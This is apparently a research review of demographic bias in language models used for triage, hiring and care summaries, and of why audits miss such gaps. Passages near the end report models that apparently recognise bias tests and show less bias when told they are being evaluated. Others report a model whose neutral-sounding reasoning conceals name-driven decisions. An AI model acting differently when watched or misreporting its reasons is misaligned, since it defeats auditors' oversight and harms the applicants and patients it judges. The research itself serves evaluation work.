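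The choice of model made a much bigger difference. For the White man, one small model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another did so in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through an online service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer. If hospitals in poorer areas bought different systems from hospitals in richer ones, patients could get unequal treatment even if each system treated everyone alike, and auditing one model at a time would not reveal the gap.

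Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question about the same patient. In earlier audits of emergency triage, switching a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five models. Some of that apparent gender bias may be ordinary inconsistency, because in another study that Young and Matthews describe, repeating an identical prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of a model's decisions. In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question.

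Small details of the test's design could also have produced a false result. Gemma rated the pain of patients called Greg Baker slightly lower than everyone else's, including Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, Gemma would have seemed biased in favour of every other group. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it. A test like that would find no bias because the models weren't assessing the pain themselves.

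The two audits conflict less than they seem to. The largest gaps in Omar's audit involved mental health, and the groups included homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, whom the pain audit left out. A triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, which Young and Matthews summarise, is consistent with both results. It compared models' decisions with what happened to the patients, and found harmful changes in priority for homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use but not for race, language or insurance.

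*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found contrary evidence on sex. Qwen's responses suggested that women needed less pain medication. The pain audit tested newer Qwen models on a different task, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

#### Right and wrong answers

Fewer medical studies measure error-rate gaps directly. One of them, FairMedQA, used 801 medical exam cases with different descriptions of the patient. Young and Matthews report that the accuracy of twelve models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points. The null result for pain doesn't rule out gaps in other kinds of medical questions.

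*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and that the public already uses. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, for example by telling people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

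Clinicians or language models also wrote most of the cases in these tests, and they describe symptoms clearly and in standard English, while patients use their own words. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that evaluations rarely account for dialect or limited English, even though the software is very sensitive to both. A model that gives a Black patient and a White patient the same advice based on a doctor's description could still misunderstand one of them when they type their own symptoms.

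## How a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in outcomes

Many of the gaps that researchers find in language models are small, such as a third of a point out of 100 or a salary estimate 1% lower. Employers turn scores into decisions, like whether to interview or reject an applicant, usually in several steps. Each step can make a small gap larger or smaller.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

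Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in two groups, and group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations below group A's. This gap is so small that a randomly chosen person from group B would outscore a randomly chosen person from group A 47% of the time.

Measure scores in standard deviations from A's average, and write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With a threshold of $c$, the employer selects $1-\Phi(c)$ of group A. A person in B must be $c+0.1$ standard deviations above B's own average to reach the same threshold, so

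$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{1-\Phi(c+0.1)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

To select the top 10% of A, the employer sets $c$ at 1.282. Only 8.35% of a normal distribution lies above 1.382, so the ratio is 8.35 divided by 10, or about 0.84. The same steps give the other rows:

| Share of A selected | Threshold $c$ | Share of B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 8.35% | 0.84 |
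| 1% | 2.326 | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The ratio of the two groups' selection rates drops below 0.8 once the employer selects less than about 3.7% of group A. The same model therefore passes the four-fifths rule when an employer interviews one applicant in ten but fails it when an employer interviews one in a hundred.

This happens because the curves are almost the same height near the middle, but B's curve is lower than A's by a growing proportion as scores rise. If the groups are the same size, there are about 79 people from B for every 100 from A at a score of 2.326, and the ratio keeps falling above that.

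A stricter threshold lowers the ratio between the groups' selection rates, but it also shrinks the difference in percentage points, which makes a failing ratio hard to confirm. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the 1% threshold selects about 100 people from A and 76 from B. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The 50% threshold selects 5,000 from A and 4,602 from B, a difference far larger than chance would explain, yet that ratio passes comfortably.

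A model that rates people from 1 to 5 gives many of them the same score, so moving the threshold by one step changes the outcome for everyone with that score. In the Texas hiring simulation, one such step reversed the racial pattern. UK police also changed the size of a demographic gap in face searches just by moving a threshold.

Groups can also differ in spread. Suppose A and B have the same average score but B's scores are 5% less spread out, perhaps because the model is worse at interpreting B's writing and gives it more middling scores. An auditor who compared only average scores would miss the difference, but the impact ratio falls from 1 at the 50% threshold to 0.72 at the 1% threshold, which is worse than in the first example.

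An overall ratio can hide failures in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines four years of recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. These were live recommendations about 3.4 million people applying to 156 employers, though the software isn't a language model. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

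The cause differed from the one in the worked example. The researchers applied a cut-off of 0.5 to every score, but pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, using the client's current employees as examples of success. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the true number of failing positions could be higher.

### From one stage to the next

When a hiring process has several stages, the stages' impact ratios multiply. If people in group B pass each of three stages at 0.9 times the rate of people in group A, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

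A later stage can also undo a gap. Suppose the two groups are equally good, and the model scores people correctly except that it marks everyone in B down by 0.1 standard deviations. The employer rejects everyone who scores below a cutoff that passes the top half of A. Interviewers who judge perfectly then hire the best tenth of each group's original applicants. The people in B whom the model wrongly rejected were all barely above average, so none of them would have been hired anyway, and the final ratio of the two groups' hiring rates is 1.

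If the model makes the 10% cut instead, the ratio is 0.84, and interviewers can't correct the gap because they never meet the people the model rejected. Real interviewers make mistakes, so some of the gap would usually remain even in the first case, but a biased score does the most damage when it is used to make the strictest cut.

Combining the score with other evidence also narrows the gap. If the employer averages the model's score with an unrelated, unbiased test that has the same spread, the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.07 standard deviations. At the 1% threshold, this raises the ratio of the groups' selection rates from 0.76 to 0.83.

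#### Summaries of résumés

A language model often passes on a written summary as well as a number, and the gap between groups then depends on how the next reader interprets the wording. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this using 1,073 artificial résumés matched to real job advertisements. They gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Four models from 2024 wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to call every applicant "they", and almost no summary revealed the name.

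The facts barely changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but sometimes it changed a lot, especially in the three open models. For one chief executive's job, Llama used the phrase "the ability to direct staff" for an applicant with an Asian woman's name and "staff management" for the same applicant with a Black man's name. The second phrase sounds like something the applicant has done.

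Two models then acted as judges and scored the applicants' fit for the job out of 10. Nghiem and colleagues compared every pair of names on the same résumé and counted how often one version reached a threshold of 6 and the other didn't. These are the results for summaries written by Gemma:

| What the judge read | Decisions that flipped, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Decisions that flipped, Gemma as judge |
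|---|---|---|
| The résumé itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Letting the judge also read the three factual sentences diluted the gap, reducing the flips by half or more. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full summary was slightly more stable than the résumé. The dilution was weaker for résumés whose evaluative sentences varied most with the name. In the top tenth by this measure, scores for the full summary differed by at least two points in 15.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% when the judge read the résumés.

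The evaluative sentence did not consistently help or hurt any group. When the judges read the résumés directly, names included, they scored some racial groups consistently higher. Summarising removed that pattern and left outcomes that were closer to random. An impact ratio would not detect this randomness because the gains and losses cancel out across groups.

Much of the variation had little to do with names. When the researchers ran the same name twice, the wording also shifted sharply in 72% to 88% of the cases where it had shifted sharply with a change of name. Some of the flips in the table would therefore probably have happened without a change of name. The judges were also models, so the experiment can't show how a recruiter would react to the same sentences.

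#### Summaries of care records

Summaries can also be skewed consistently in one direction. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used 617 descriptions of older people's needs written by social workers at a London local authority. Each description had a male and a female version, identical apart from the person's sex, and four models summarised both.

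Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure. An earlier version of Gemma than the one in the résumé study described men's problems more directly. It used "disabled" or a close variant 19 times, 18 of them about men. It used "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, it wrote that the man had a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, while the woman was independent "despite her limitations".

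Rickman chose those pairs because they were striking. Across all the summaries, Gemma used only about 5% more words about physical health for men. The difference came mainly from omissions from women's summaries, since the models almost never invented a diagnosis. Gemma also opened women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes" much more often than men's, and these phrases take up space without adding information about the woman.

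Care services in Britain and the United States already use language models to write and summarise records. Councils allocate care according to need, so a care manager who reads the milder summary might act more slowly or offer less. Rickman didn't measure whether that happens. A face-to-face assessment should correct some of the first impression, though Rickman thinks expecting a full correction would be optimistic.

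### Whether human reviewers correct the gap

Employers often respond to worries about biased software by saying that a person makes the final decision. That helps only if the person disagrees with the software in the right cases.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study of 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In the remaining trials, participants always chose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted which group they favoured.

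Without advice, participants favoured the White men for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. The researchers then showed them recommendations supposedly from an AI system. When the advice leaned moderately towards White men, at rates taken from tests of real embedding models, the figure rose to 75%. Advice that recommended only White men raised it to 90%, and advice that recommended only the other two men lowered it to 9%. Participants departed significantly from the advice only when it was completely one-sided, and even then only slightly. Some who called the advice poor still moved a long way towards it.

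The 90% figure counts sessions, so it overstates the difference in each man's chances. Participants choose three of the four candidates, so even those who favour the White men must also choose one of the others. At 90%, a White candidate gets an interview about 95% of the time and a non-White candidate about 55%, so the impact ratio is still only 0.58.

The design also made the advice easy to follow, since the four candidates were equally good and most participants were not professional recruiters. The result is good evidence that people accept biased recommendations when candidates are equally qualified, but weaker evidence that they would pass over a clearly better applicant on the software's recommendation.

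In a European experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory system. The professionals followed both kinds of advice equally often. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice and acted on their own preferences, for example by treating some nationalities as more reliable than others. According to the European Commission, their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected the outcome. The Washington participants had shown no racial preference of their own, so the advice could influence them more. Human review did not reliably filter out discrimination in either experiment.

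The best case for human review comes from child protection. Since 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score based on public records to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The score doesn't come from a language model, but it informs real decisions. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations alone were more racially disparate than the decisions workers made with its help. Rittenhouse (2026) compares those decisions with the period before the tool and finds that its introduction reduced the differences between Black and White children in investigations and removals from home. Both findings can be true if workers using the tool produced smaller disparities than either the workers or the tool alone.

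Human review can correct a score only if workers are willing to disagree with it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that in child-abuse hotline screening, newer staff followed the risk score more closely than senior staff who had made these decisions before the tool existed. An agency with high turnover could gradually lose the workers most able to correct the score.

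### When many employers use one model

Someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, and the extra chances normally reduce the relative gap between groups. Suppose ten employers each select 10% of A and 8.35% of B, as in the second row of the threshold table. If they decide independently, 65% of people in A and 58% of people in B who apply to all ten will be selected at least once, a ratio of 0.89, compared with 0.835 at a single employer.

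If all ten employers use the same model with the same criteria and threshold, each applicant gets the same result from every employer. The ratio stays at 0.84, and about nine in ten people in each group are rejected by all ten, compared with 35% of A and 42% of B when the employers decide independently. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar systems algorithmic monoculture.

The market is already fairly concentrated. By May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used HireVue, and Workday, another big supplier, faces a lawsuit over claims that its software unfairly screened people out, as eWeek's *Stanford Study* notes.

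Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the problem a measure:

$$\text{homogenisation} = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' separate failure rates}}$$

If two systems each fail 20% of people and their failures are independent, both would be expected to fail the same 4% of people. If they actually fail the same 12%, the measure is 3, because shared failures are three times as common as expected.

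One study trained small models on census and credit records to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance coverage. Models trained on the same records usually made wrong predictions about the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source. This overlap in errors was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compared only the groups could miss it.

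Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, failures overlapped the most among systems that shared no pretrained model, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In tests on text with RoBERTa, an early language model, the overlap depended on how much the researchers retrained it for each task. None of the experiments measured hiring decisions or any system in use. They support the idea that shared components can concentrate failures on the same people, but they don't establish that every employer using one language model would reject the same applicants.

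The pymetrics data come closer, because Bommasani and colleagues could follow one person across several employers. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them, and of those who applied to ten, it recommended 4% for none. On average, pymetrics turned down 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would fail at all four and fewer than one in 5,000 at all ten. The researchers' own comparison allows for some positions being stricter than others, and it still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance predicts, at every number of applications.

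A small difference in scores can become a large difference in outcomes partly because the company stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application. One poor performance could therefore affect a person's applications for most of a year. In rarer cases, different employers used exactly the same model.

Some of the repeated rejection may have been deserved. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, and even ten separate employers would tend to agree about a weak candidate. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which total rejection was no more common than chance would produce. But that experiment's designers had tried to make the résumés equally appealing, which removes the main reason for employers to agree, so the comparison can't show how much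 of the excess came from sharing a supplier.

Applying to more jobs lowered the risk of being rejected by all of them. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only passed an applicant on to a recruiter, so getting an interview would have taken more applications.

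## Why tests before release miss gaps

A developer can test a model carefully before releasing it, and an employer can do the same with a screening tool before using it on applicants, but both can still miss differences in how the system treats groups. The test may report only an average, cover too few people, or use prompts unlike those the system later receives. The model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

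### Good averages

Suppose a system extracts people's work experience from their résumés and gets 95% of the résumés right. One group makes up 95% of applicants and another makes up 5%. The system could be right 96% of the time for the large group and 76% of the time for the small one:

$$0.95 \times 96\% + 0.05 \times 76\% = 91.2\% + 3.8\% = 95\%$$

Suppose 5% of the cases in a test come from a small group and the rest from a large one. If the model's error rate is 24% for the small group and 4% for the large group, its overall accuracy is 95%. Leaving the small group out of the test would raise that score by only one point, even though the small group's error rate is six times the large group's.

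A developer who compares versions by overall accuracy can also end up choosing the worse system. If a new version were one point more accurate for the large group and 18 points less accurate for the small one, overall accuracy would still rise slightly, to 95.05%.

Product teams often can't report results separately for each group, which is the obvious way to find gaps. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) interviewed and ran workshops with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies. A member of a team that made software to identify skills in résumés said the team had no approved way to collect the data it would need, because company privacy rules restricted personal information. Several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer demographic details, although technology workers don't represent the public well.

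Teams also struggled to decide what to measure. On a team building fraud detection software, the customer, which ran the payment platform, chose the measure of success, and the people whose payments the software might wrongly block had no say. A manager on another team said "the gas pedal is to the metal" when describing the pressure to release products in more countries and languages.

These interviews predate current language models, and three companies can't represent the whole industry. But Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about fairness in AI, so these teams were probably more interested in the problem than most.

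### Too few people

Even with the right data, a test needs a surprisingly large number of people to detect a modest gap. Suppose a system selects 51% of group A and 49% of group B, and a tester checks $n$ people from each. The observed difference will vary by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

By convention, a tester treats a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. To have an 80% probability of passing that mark, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the gap of 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

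$$n = 0.5 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.02}\right)^2 = 9{,}800$$

The tester therefore needs about 9,800 people in each group. Halving the gap to one point would quadruple that number.

Real applicants rarely divide evenly between groups. If group B makes up 5% of $N$ applicants, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{0.05N} + \frac{1}{0.95N}\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{5.26}{N}}$$

and the same calculation gives an $N$ of about 103,000, including about 5,200 people from group B. The test needs fewer people from B than before because it measures A's rate almost exactly, but few employers have 103,000 applicants to test on. With 1,000 applicants, only 50 of them from B, the smallest gap the employer could reliably detect is about 20 percentage points. A finding of "no significant difference" in a test that small is nearly worthless as reassurance.

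Detecting a gap in error rates requires even more people, because only qualified applicants count towards the rate at which a system rejects qualified people. If half the applicants are qualified and the system selects about half of those, the required number of applicants doubles to about 206,000. Someone must also determine which applicants were qualified.

#### Why pairs need fewer

A correspondence audit needs far fewer cases because it compares each file with itself. When a system selects half of all applicants, two unrelated people get different decisions half the time, mostly because their applications differ. The same file under two names usually gets the same decision twice. Only the pairs with different decisions tell the tester anything about the gap, and there is much less random variation to overcome. If $s$ is the share of pairs with different decisions, the number of pairs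 needed is roughly

$$n = s \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.02}\right)^2 = 19{,}600\,s$$

For unrelated people, $s$ is 0.5, which gives 9,800 again. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, changing the name from White to Black changed the decision in between 547 and 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, depending on the model. At those rates, detecting a two-point gap would take between about 450 and 3,000 pairs, which anyone with access to the model could run in an afternoon.

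Paired tests solve the sample-size problem only for the counterfactual gap, and their results apply only to the files and prompts the auditor tried.

### Uses nobody planned

A developer tests a general-purpose model before most of its future users have written their prompts or set their thresholds. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's overall performance improves predictably with size, but that nobody can list in advance everything it can do, because it accepts any text. An ability or a bias can stay unknown until somebody types an input that reveals it.

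To illustrate this, they had a model predict which defendants would commit another crime, a use they opposed. They drew on records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Each prompt began with 50 examples of other defendants with known outcomes. It then gave a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and the model predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. A second version of the prompt also stated the defendant's race.

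| | Accuracy | False-positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Largest language model, race left out | 63% | 1.50 |
| Largest language model, race stated | 63% | 2.21 |

A false positive here is someone the system predicted would reoffend but who didn't. Stating race didn't significantly change accuracy, so someone who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to leave race out. The racial ratio also rose with model size, starting at around 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest model had 52 billion. A developer who tested only the small versions to save money would have missed much of the problem.

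The experiment is weak evidence about crime prediction itself. The models are very old, and the records contain errors and biases. The language model also had lower false-positive rates than COMPAS for both races, although the ratio between the two races' rates was higher. The ratio of accuracy between the races showed no clear trend with model size.

Ganguli and colleagues suspected that the bias came partly from the model's original training and partly from the 50 examples in the prompt. An employer writing a prompt might similarly include 50 past applicants and whether it hired each one. The developer can't test for bias that a customer's records introduce later. The employer could test the finished system, but it may have too few applicants and no record of which groups they belong to.

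### Prompts that are too simple

A developer who correctly guesses that employers will use a model for hiring still has to guess what they will put in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that what the prompt contains can determine whether a gap appears.

The researchers used 111 real résumés from people in information technology, adding names and pronouns to signal race and sex. They prompted the model to decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included one of four warnings against discrimination, and the researchers averaged the results across the four warnings.

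With a bare prompt, the gaps between groups were at most about two percentage points. This agreed with earlier studies, which had concluded that a simple warning was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across all the settings was about 12 points, and it reached 15 with one warning. The gaps all favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

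Small changes could hide the gap again. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap with Meta's description disappeared, so an auditor who ran only that test would have cleared the models. The gap came back when the prompt added that the company would accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The researchers suspected that Meta's language about people "from all backgrounds" caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps.

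High approval rates may be part of the explanation. With the bare prompt, the four open models approved between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left few close decisions that a name could change. With realistic details, Mistral Small approved only 40% and the smaller of two Gemma 3 models 54%. But approval rates can't be the full explanation, because the other two models still approved about 80% and developed gaps too.

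A company's name alone is probably not enough to cause gaps this large. The prompts in Gao and colleagues' audit also named a real company and city, and the largest racial gap among the 14 models they tested was 3 points. But those prompts didn't describe the company's culture or tell the models to be selective, and the audit covered mostly different models, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

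#### A college instead of a name

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the names. They added one line to each résumé saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. They matched the colleges by region and approximate academic standing.

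With Meta's description in the prompt, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, by at most 7.6 points. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so the line may have signalled more than race. The best evidence that race mattered is that the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signal for race, which they had located using unrelated text. A test that only swapped candidates' names would have missed this gap.

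#### Reasons that sound neutral

Reading a model's explanations may not reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of three commercial models in settings where their decisions differed significantly by group. They searched it for keywords, then had another model read it, and found no explanation that mentioned race or sex.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its interview recommendation rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for White candidates, and for women than for men. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, though the model's reasoning never referred to either.

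One of those résumés belonged to a military IT specialist with an engineering degree and about 20 years of experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model's response said that the format could be more polished and that all the experience was in government, but that the skills would transfer, and it recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the response listed the same strengths and weaknesses but concluded that the weaknesses might keep him out of the top tier. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, so only someone who saw both could tell that something was wrong, and a real recruiter would see just one.

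A difference within a single pair of résumés could be ordinary inconsistency, but a 10-point gap across all the résumés is much harder to attribute to chance.

The study generally used prompts without detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with White candidates and male with female candidates. All the models it tested are now at least a year old. Its prompts were more realistic than earlier ones, but no employer was using them. The size of any particular gap is less well supported than the finding that a model may show no gap with one prompt but show one with another.

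### Tests that models recognise

Matched applications are good experimental design for a correspondence audit, but they rarely appear in actual use, particularly side by side. A model that has learned to recognize bias tests could therefore show less bias in the audit than in actual use.

Martin Lukk built *FairFund-Bench* partly to check for this. Fourteen models read invented appeals from people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education, and in one task they divided $10,000 among several of them. When the appeals were identical apart from names signalling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by attaching the names to different appeals, rotating them so that each racial group appeared with each appeal equally often. Equal splits fell to 2%, and the average gap between White people and other groups rose from $36 to $121. The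 gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Some of that increase may be due to chance. The averages ignore which group each model favoured, so they are raised by random variation, which is greater when the appeals differ. The gaps were also small compared with the effect of why a person needed money. People who had lost a job through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than people who had chosen to quit or caused their own trouble in a similar way.

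Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open models were better at this than smaller ones. Measuring this ability is difficult, though. Li and colleagues found that a question that reveals recognition in one model can do little better than chance on another. How models compare at telling tests from real conversations also depends on which model wrote the "real" ones.

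A model's ability to recognise a test matters here only if it changes how the model behaves. The most direct evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values distort their answers, a different bias from the demographic kind. When the researchers began each prompt with a sentence saying that the model was being evaluated, the bias fell in almost every model, and the overall drop was large. Without that sentence, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test.

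#### 40,726 requests and no confirmed gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tried to separate the effects of the test from the effects of race and sex. They checked whether Lukk's results would hold for hiring, lending and medical triage. They invented 12 profiles in each field and gave each one 40 names, five for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They sent a total of 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.

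Vohra and Ravikiran chose 36 comparisons in advance, one for each combination of three fields, three kinds of task and four pairs of groups (Black and White, Hispanic and White, Asian and White, and women and men). After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none showed a reliable difference. The closest result to a gap was a slight advantage for Black names in hiring and lending ratings, just under 0.05 points on the five-point scale.

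Being listed first raised an applicant by an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This effect was about twice as large as the largest effect of race or sex (0.094 standard deviations against 0.049), but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that list order mattered more.

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models requests they had received earlier and asked what each one had been for. When the applications had been identical except for names signalling race, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list, and they described 89% of these requests as bias tests when answering in their own words. For disguised tests, they picked the fairness option 70% of the time but described only 2% as bias tests in their own words. They also picked the fairness option for 74% of similar requests that contained no difference in race or sex, so much of the apparent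 recognition came from including the answer in the list.

The models gave equal ranks to every set of identical applications, as Lukk's results suggested they would, but they also did so when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. A model that ranks identical applications equally may be giving the correct answer, and need not have a hidden preference. Lukk had found few equal splits when the appeals differed in why the person needed money, but a fair judge might take that difference into account. The obvious version of the test reveals very little, because a biased model and a fair one can both pass it.

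The researchers also caught a false gap in their own work. In an extra check of the wording, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the method of assigning names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. The difference disappeared once every group had the same applications.

#### What the null result leaves open

The evidence against a gap is strongest for yes-or-no hiring decisions. The rates of yes decisions for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the data were precise enough to make a gap much above half a point unlikely. The estimates from hiring rankings were also fairly precise after the researchers added 600 more sets of applications, though they decided to add them after seeing the first results.

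The ratings in all three fields were precise enough to rule out an advantage for Black names as large as the 0.09 points Lukk found. But the lending and triage rankings could have missed a gap as small as Lukk's, in which Asian people ranked 0.067 places lower than White people. In their main rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect differences of at least 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage. When they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to test their method, it recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not tell gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

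Twelve profiles per field is a small sample of the applications that people write. Names were the only demographic cue, so the result doesn't cover dialect, a stated disability or a college. The prompts were also very short and contained no company description or demand for selectivity, so these may be the same conditions under which Karvonen and Marks's models passed. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning off, but an employer might leave it on. In a small follow-up with two models, turning it on reduced the slight advantage for Black names.

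### Why careful audits disagree

Published audits of language models often contradict one another. *FairFund-Bench* lists studies that found advantages for women and minorities and others that found penalties, using similar tasks and some of the same models. Even studies of GPT-3.5 alone have disagreed. Differences in the studies' questions explain much of the disagreement.

The best-documented reason is probably that results depend on which cue a test uses to signal a user's race, such as a name or a dialect. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted a model's answers across thousands of questions. The shifts for Black and White users were almost identical when the cue was of the same kind, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it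 signalled.

A test's result can also depend on whether it states a person's group or only hints at it. In the mortgage experiments, stating the applicant's race produced a gap of 8.5 points, while using a name produced a gap of 1.3 points. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that the net bias in most models' decisions fell when names replaced explicit labels. This may help explain why Wang and colleagues, who stated each candidate's race, sex and disability, found larger preferences than many audits that used names. Audits that use names can also get different results from each other because they chose different names. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) avoids names for this reason and signals a person's group through characteristics, such as wrinkles for age.

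Researchers also ask models for different outputs. Lukk mentions earlier work by Huy Nghiem and others in which the same two models preferred women when choosing whom to hire but gave women lower salaries. That would explain why many hiring audits found an advantage for women while the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues found one for men. When Keita and colleagues asked their models to recommend jobs, they found only a slight tilt towards management for men. For multiple-choice fairness tests, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) counts ten interchangeable ways to display the answer options and finds that results depend on which one the tester uses.

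Whether a model rates people one at a time or ranks them together explains less than it first seemed to. Lukk's 14 models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian people slightly higher than White people, by 0.05 to 0.09 points out of 5. When the models ranked people instead, Asian people fell slightly behind and Black people had no advantage. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's charity appeals on their five models, the differences were in the same direction as Lukk's but too uncertain to confirm them. The reversal may come from something about the appeals or from the rules of the task, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

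An audit's result also depends on the age of the model. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same postings and names, so the design of the audit can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White candidates while several later models favoured Black ones. Audits from 2023 and 2026 could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be accurate for the models they tested.

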